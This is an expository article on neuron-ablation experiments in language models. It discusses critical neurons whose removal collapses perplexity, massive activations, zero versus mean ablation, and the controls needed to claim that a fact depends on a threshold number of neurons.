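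The "Paris" example comes from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which looked for small groups of neurons whose loss ruins a model's ability to predict text. Qin and colleagues added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting at the top of the list, they then zeroed one more neuron at a time until the model's perplexity on the passage rose at least tenfold.

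In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, causing a collapse required zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons, and 18 of the models needed no more than 13. On Wikipedia articles, zeroing three neurons raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B from 10 to about 22,000 and that of Gemma-7B from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, while zeroing 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B raised its perplexity only from 7 to 101. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered factual questions, mathematics and programming. Guessing would score about 25% on one of these benchmarks, which offers four options per question, so the models had stopped giving usable answers.

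For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical neurons. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Softmax can't explain this jump, so the neurons must interact. The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log-probability of the right token. In the 1B model, the increases in this average from removing each of the four neurons alone add up to 0.09, but removing all four together raises it by 11.4. Models are also unsure of many tokens in ordinary text, so a steady loss of support for the right token would raise perplexity early.

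Qin and colleagues suggest that each critical neuron depends on input from the others, but that the remaining neurons can partly compensate for a loss. The table supports only the second idea, since any one of the four neurons is enough to keep perplexity within about twice its normal level, as in an OR gate. Removing one would do serious damage if each neuron needed the others, as in an AND gate.

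Most of the critical neurons are in the first and last few layers. They seem to be outputs of the MLP block's last matrix. Liu and colleagues also counted these outputs as neurons, so "three neurons" is not comparable with a count of three hidden neurons. In three small models, zeroing the 1,000 highest-ranked units in the block's two earlier matrices raised perplexity to no more than 500.

The search doesn't use any particular fact. It found three critical neurons in the DeepSeek model whether the passage was about polar bears, Wall Street or Albert Einstein, and in all five languages tested. Zeroing the neurons found in one version of a model also wrecked versions that were trained differently after the initial stage. In their conference slides, Qin and colleagues say that the neurons control basic language processing rather than isolated knowledge. The number of critical neurons is therefore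 a threshold for language ability. Zeroing that many removes "Paris" from the output along with everything else, and the output can't show whether some layer still computes the right answer.

### Damage before the collapse

A model can be badly damaged while its perplexity still looks normal. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* tested two models that describe pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7b and InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b, using both perplexity and the CLIP score, which measures how well a text matches an image.

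The researchers zeroed hidden units in LLaVA's language model and showed it pictures of cars. Zeroing the first four units lowered the CLIP score of its descriptions from 31 to 21, while perplexity stayed steady. The researchers treated scores between 15 and 22 as no better than pairing images with random texts, and some descriptions at this stage contained stray fragments such as "archivi". Zeroing a fifth unit raised perplexity from its original 2.3 to about 8,600, and the model produced only end-of-sentence tokens. InstructBLIP declined in the same two stages, but its perplexity rose only to 76, after 1,200 units were zeroed.

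Qin and colleagues seem to have zeroed MLP outputs instead. LLaVA collapsed after four removals, and InstructBLIP after 1,000 to 14,400, depending on the object in the picture. They conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust, but they ranked LLaVA's units by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient. Gradients tend to miss units that can replace one another, so InstructBLIP's higher counts may partly reflect a worse search.

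Damage to the parts that process images had a different effect. Zeroing 0.3% to 1.6% of the units in the module that links InstructBLIP's vision and language components lowered the CLIP score to about 22 or less, but perplexity only doubled or tripled. The model could still write, though its text matched the picture poorly. Losing a single fact should look more like this, with a wrong answer in otherwise normal text.

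### Is this a phase transition?

Qin and colleagues call the sudden rise in perplexity a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system, such as water freezing, as a quantity like temperature passes a critical value. The change is perfectly sharp only in the theoretical limit of infinitely many parts. A collapse that grows predictably sharper with model size might be evidence of a similar transition in language models.

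The published results don't show such a pattern. The smallest and largest Qwen models both collapse after three removals, and with so few steps, a discontinuity would look the same as a steep but continuous curve. Qwen2.5-32B barely fits the description, since its perplexity had not risen a hundredfold even after 1,000 removals. The term usefully describes the curves, but the experiments don't establish anything stronger.

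Qin and colleagues also varied the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B. Halving the activations raised perplexity from 5.5 to 6.1, but reducing them to 30% raised it to 2,194, and zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. The collapse is steep, though measurements at a few strengths can't show whether it is discontinuous. Reversing the activations at full strength raised perplexity only to 26, so their size seems to matter more than their sign. If later layers used these neurons to tell one fact from another, reversing the signal should do at least as much harm as removing it.

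### Signals that stay the same

An activation can be large and indispensable but carry no information about the question. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts, and the same formula works for a neuron:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

$\mu$ is the neuron's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with prompt $x$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that mean ablation preserves $\mu$, while zero ablation removes it. If zeroing a neuron changes the answer but setting it to its mean doesn't, the answer depends on the constant part, $\mu$.

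*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that up to four values in the residual stream of a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B were thousands of times larger than the typical value. The largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. Zeroing these values made perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead left both almost unchanged. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no damage.

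Later attention heads attend mostly to the tokens with these huge values. Without these values, the heads presumably bring in information from elsewhere that they would normally leave out, which would disrupt answers to all kinds of questions. However, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated both interventions on a wider range of models and questions whether suppressing such values is always harmful.

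The critical neurons in LLaVA may create these constants. LLaVA's language model is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA2-7B, in which the huge values appear in two dimensions of the stream at layer 2 and persist until layer 30. Two of LLaVA's four critical MLP outputs are in the second layer, where the values should appear, and the other two are in the second-to-last layer, where they should disappear. Checking whether the dimensions match would test this explanation, as would setting the outputs to their averages. Qin and colleagues leave open the possibility of a link between their critical neurons and the tokens that attract so much attention. They showed that the collapse doesn't depend on numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors but not the loss of a constant signal.

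### Twelve neurons that seem to carry a fact

Removing a constant signal can also have a modest effect that looks much more like losing a fact. Before the Lion King experiment, Yavuz tested this by asking Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers based on how zeroing them changed the margin between the two letters.

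Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up nearly perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$), and no pair interacted by more than the threshold. When Yavuz rephrased the questions, the subsets ranked in nearly the same order by effect (correlations of 0.96 to 1.00). On ten new questions, zeroing the neurons lowered the margin by 24%. By these standards, Yavuz had found neurons that help the model recall capitals.

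Yavuz then replaced the activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% at most, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The activations hardly varied between questions. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, and their size was about 2.5, so replacing them changed them only about a twentieth as much as zeroing them did. If the effect is proportional to the change, the 27% drop from zeroing would shrink to little more than 1%, close to what Yavuz measured.

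The 12 neurons still count as carriers, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry anything that distinguishes Paris from another capital. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the options. The neurons may respond to the two-option format or to the relation "capital of". Every question used that relation, so swapping values between capital questions can't rule out the second explanation. Swapping in values from two-option questions about currencies could help to distinguish the two.

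No subset of the 12 neurons lowered the margin by even half, so the experiment doesn't give a recall threshold. But removing the same neurons could flip the answer if other ablations had already brought the margin close to zero. An experimenter who zeroed these neurons along with others would then count them towards the number needed to recall Paris.

### The effect of the replacement value

Setting an activation to a new value removes information about the prompt and may also add misleading information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make the model respond as if it had been given a different prompt, or put later layers into states that never occurred in training.

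High perplexity can be a sign of spoofing. A model that had simply lost all its information could spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Its perplexity would equal the vocabulary size, about 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3 models. The collapsed 1B model's perplexity was 12 times as high, so it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation sets a component to the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least. This constant contains no information about the prompt, so if another replacement that ignores the prompt does more damage, the extra damage must come from the replacement itself. For the median component in GPT-2 small's two-names task, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component was therefore avoidable. Some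 of this avoidable damage comes from losing a constant signal, which the best constant can preserve.

Zero and mean ablation agree when a component's average activation is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them on grammar tests in seven models. In the five models whose average activations were near zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.54. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found agreement when it removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, while general performance fell by 1% with either.

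The effect of removing neurons can depend heavily on what replaces their activations. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) randomly removed half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48% when they replaced the activations with zeros and to 50% when they used means, but it fell to between 18% and 27% when they used activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text. With a threshold of 40% accuracy, the model would have passed under the first two methods and failed under the others, although each method removed the same neurons.

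The choice of replacement values for ablated neurons can change the size of an effect without changing the conclusion. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating neurons important for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points when the replacement values came from contrasting prompts, but by only 6.2 points when they were averages. Accuracy on other tasks fell by less than a point with either method. Both methods showed that the neurons were specialised, but they could give very different estimates of how many neurons must survive.

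Mean ablation can also create activations that never occur in normal use. Suppose two neurons are always either both at 0 or both at 4. Setting one to its average of 2 produces a combination the model never normally sees, whatever value the other has. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats its main experiments with averages to check that the results don't depend on using zero. A threshold that stays about the same under several ablation methods is more credible than one measured only by setting neurons to zero.

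### What a claim about one fact's threshold needs

Suppose an experimenter claims that a model needs at least seven of 12 neurons to recall that Paris is the capital of France. The experimenter needs several controls to support this claim, because no single control rules out every other explanation.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons matched for number, layer and typical activation | Any loss of this size changes the answer | The chosen neurons supply something every answer needs |
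| Values from other facts | The answer changed only because a constant signal was missing | The new values changed the answer by supporting a wrong one |
| Unrelated facts and general text | The ablation damaged recall or language as a whole | The neurons serve every fact about France, or every capital |
| Several wordings | The threshold applies to only one way of asking | The model can still recall the fact with an untested wording |
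| Clean margin | A low threshold needs many carriers, or a high one needs few | The surviving carriers interact |
| Curves for single facts | A gradual average hides sharp individual drops | A sharp drop comes from softmax or from general damage |

Comparing the chosen neurons with only one random group could make them look special or ordinary by luck, because ablating some random groups does far more damage than ablating others. When Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random units in one part of Llama-3.2-1B's MLP blocks, perplexity averaged 113 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 191. Random groups can also do nearly as much damage as the chosen one. Under mean ablation, the grammar units in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* lowered accuracy by 7.9% on average, compared with 5.8% for random units.

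If the neurons carry something specific to Paris, replacing their values with values from other facts should change the answer. In the two-step questions that Yavuz tested later, values from a different question did about as much damage as zeros in Qwen3-1.7B. This is the opposite of the result for capitals, and it means that the neurons' activations differ between questions in ways that affect the answer. But the replacement values could also have disrupted the computation by adding unrelated content. Testing the same neurons on other questions helps to check this. When Yavuz patched neurons chosen for one question while the model answered another, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%, compared with over 150% for the original question.

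The unrelated facts used as controls should have margins similar to the target fact's before ablation. Suppose an ablation lowers every margin by 3. If "Paris" starts at 2 and the controls start at 6, only "Paris" flips, so general damage looks like the loss of one fact. Comparing margins instead of answers would reveal the problem. The controls should also include other capitals and other facts about France, because ablating neurons that carry a relation or an entity would leave most unrelated facts intact. Testing on general text is still necessary to detect a collapse of language ability, but such text mentions capitals too rarely to reveal damage to that relation.

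Testing several wordings also requires checking that the intact model answers each one correctly with a reasonable margin. Otherwise, a wording may fail after the ablation only because it was already closer to failure than the others.

The curve for a single fact is most informative next to a curve for general text. In the DeepSeek example, the odds on "Paris" fell by a factor of about 3 at the second removal and about 170,000 at the third. The same three removals raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8 to about 22,000, so the sudden drop is not strong evidence of a threshold specific to recalling the capital of France.
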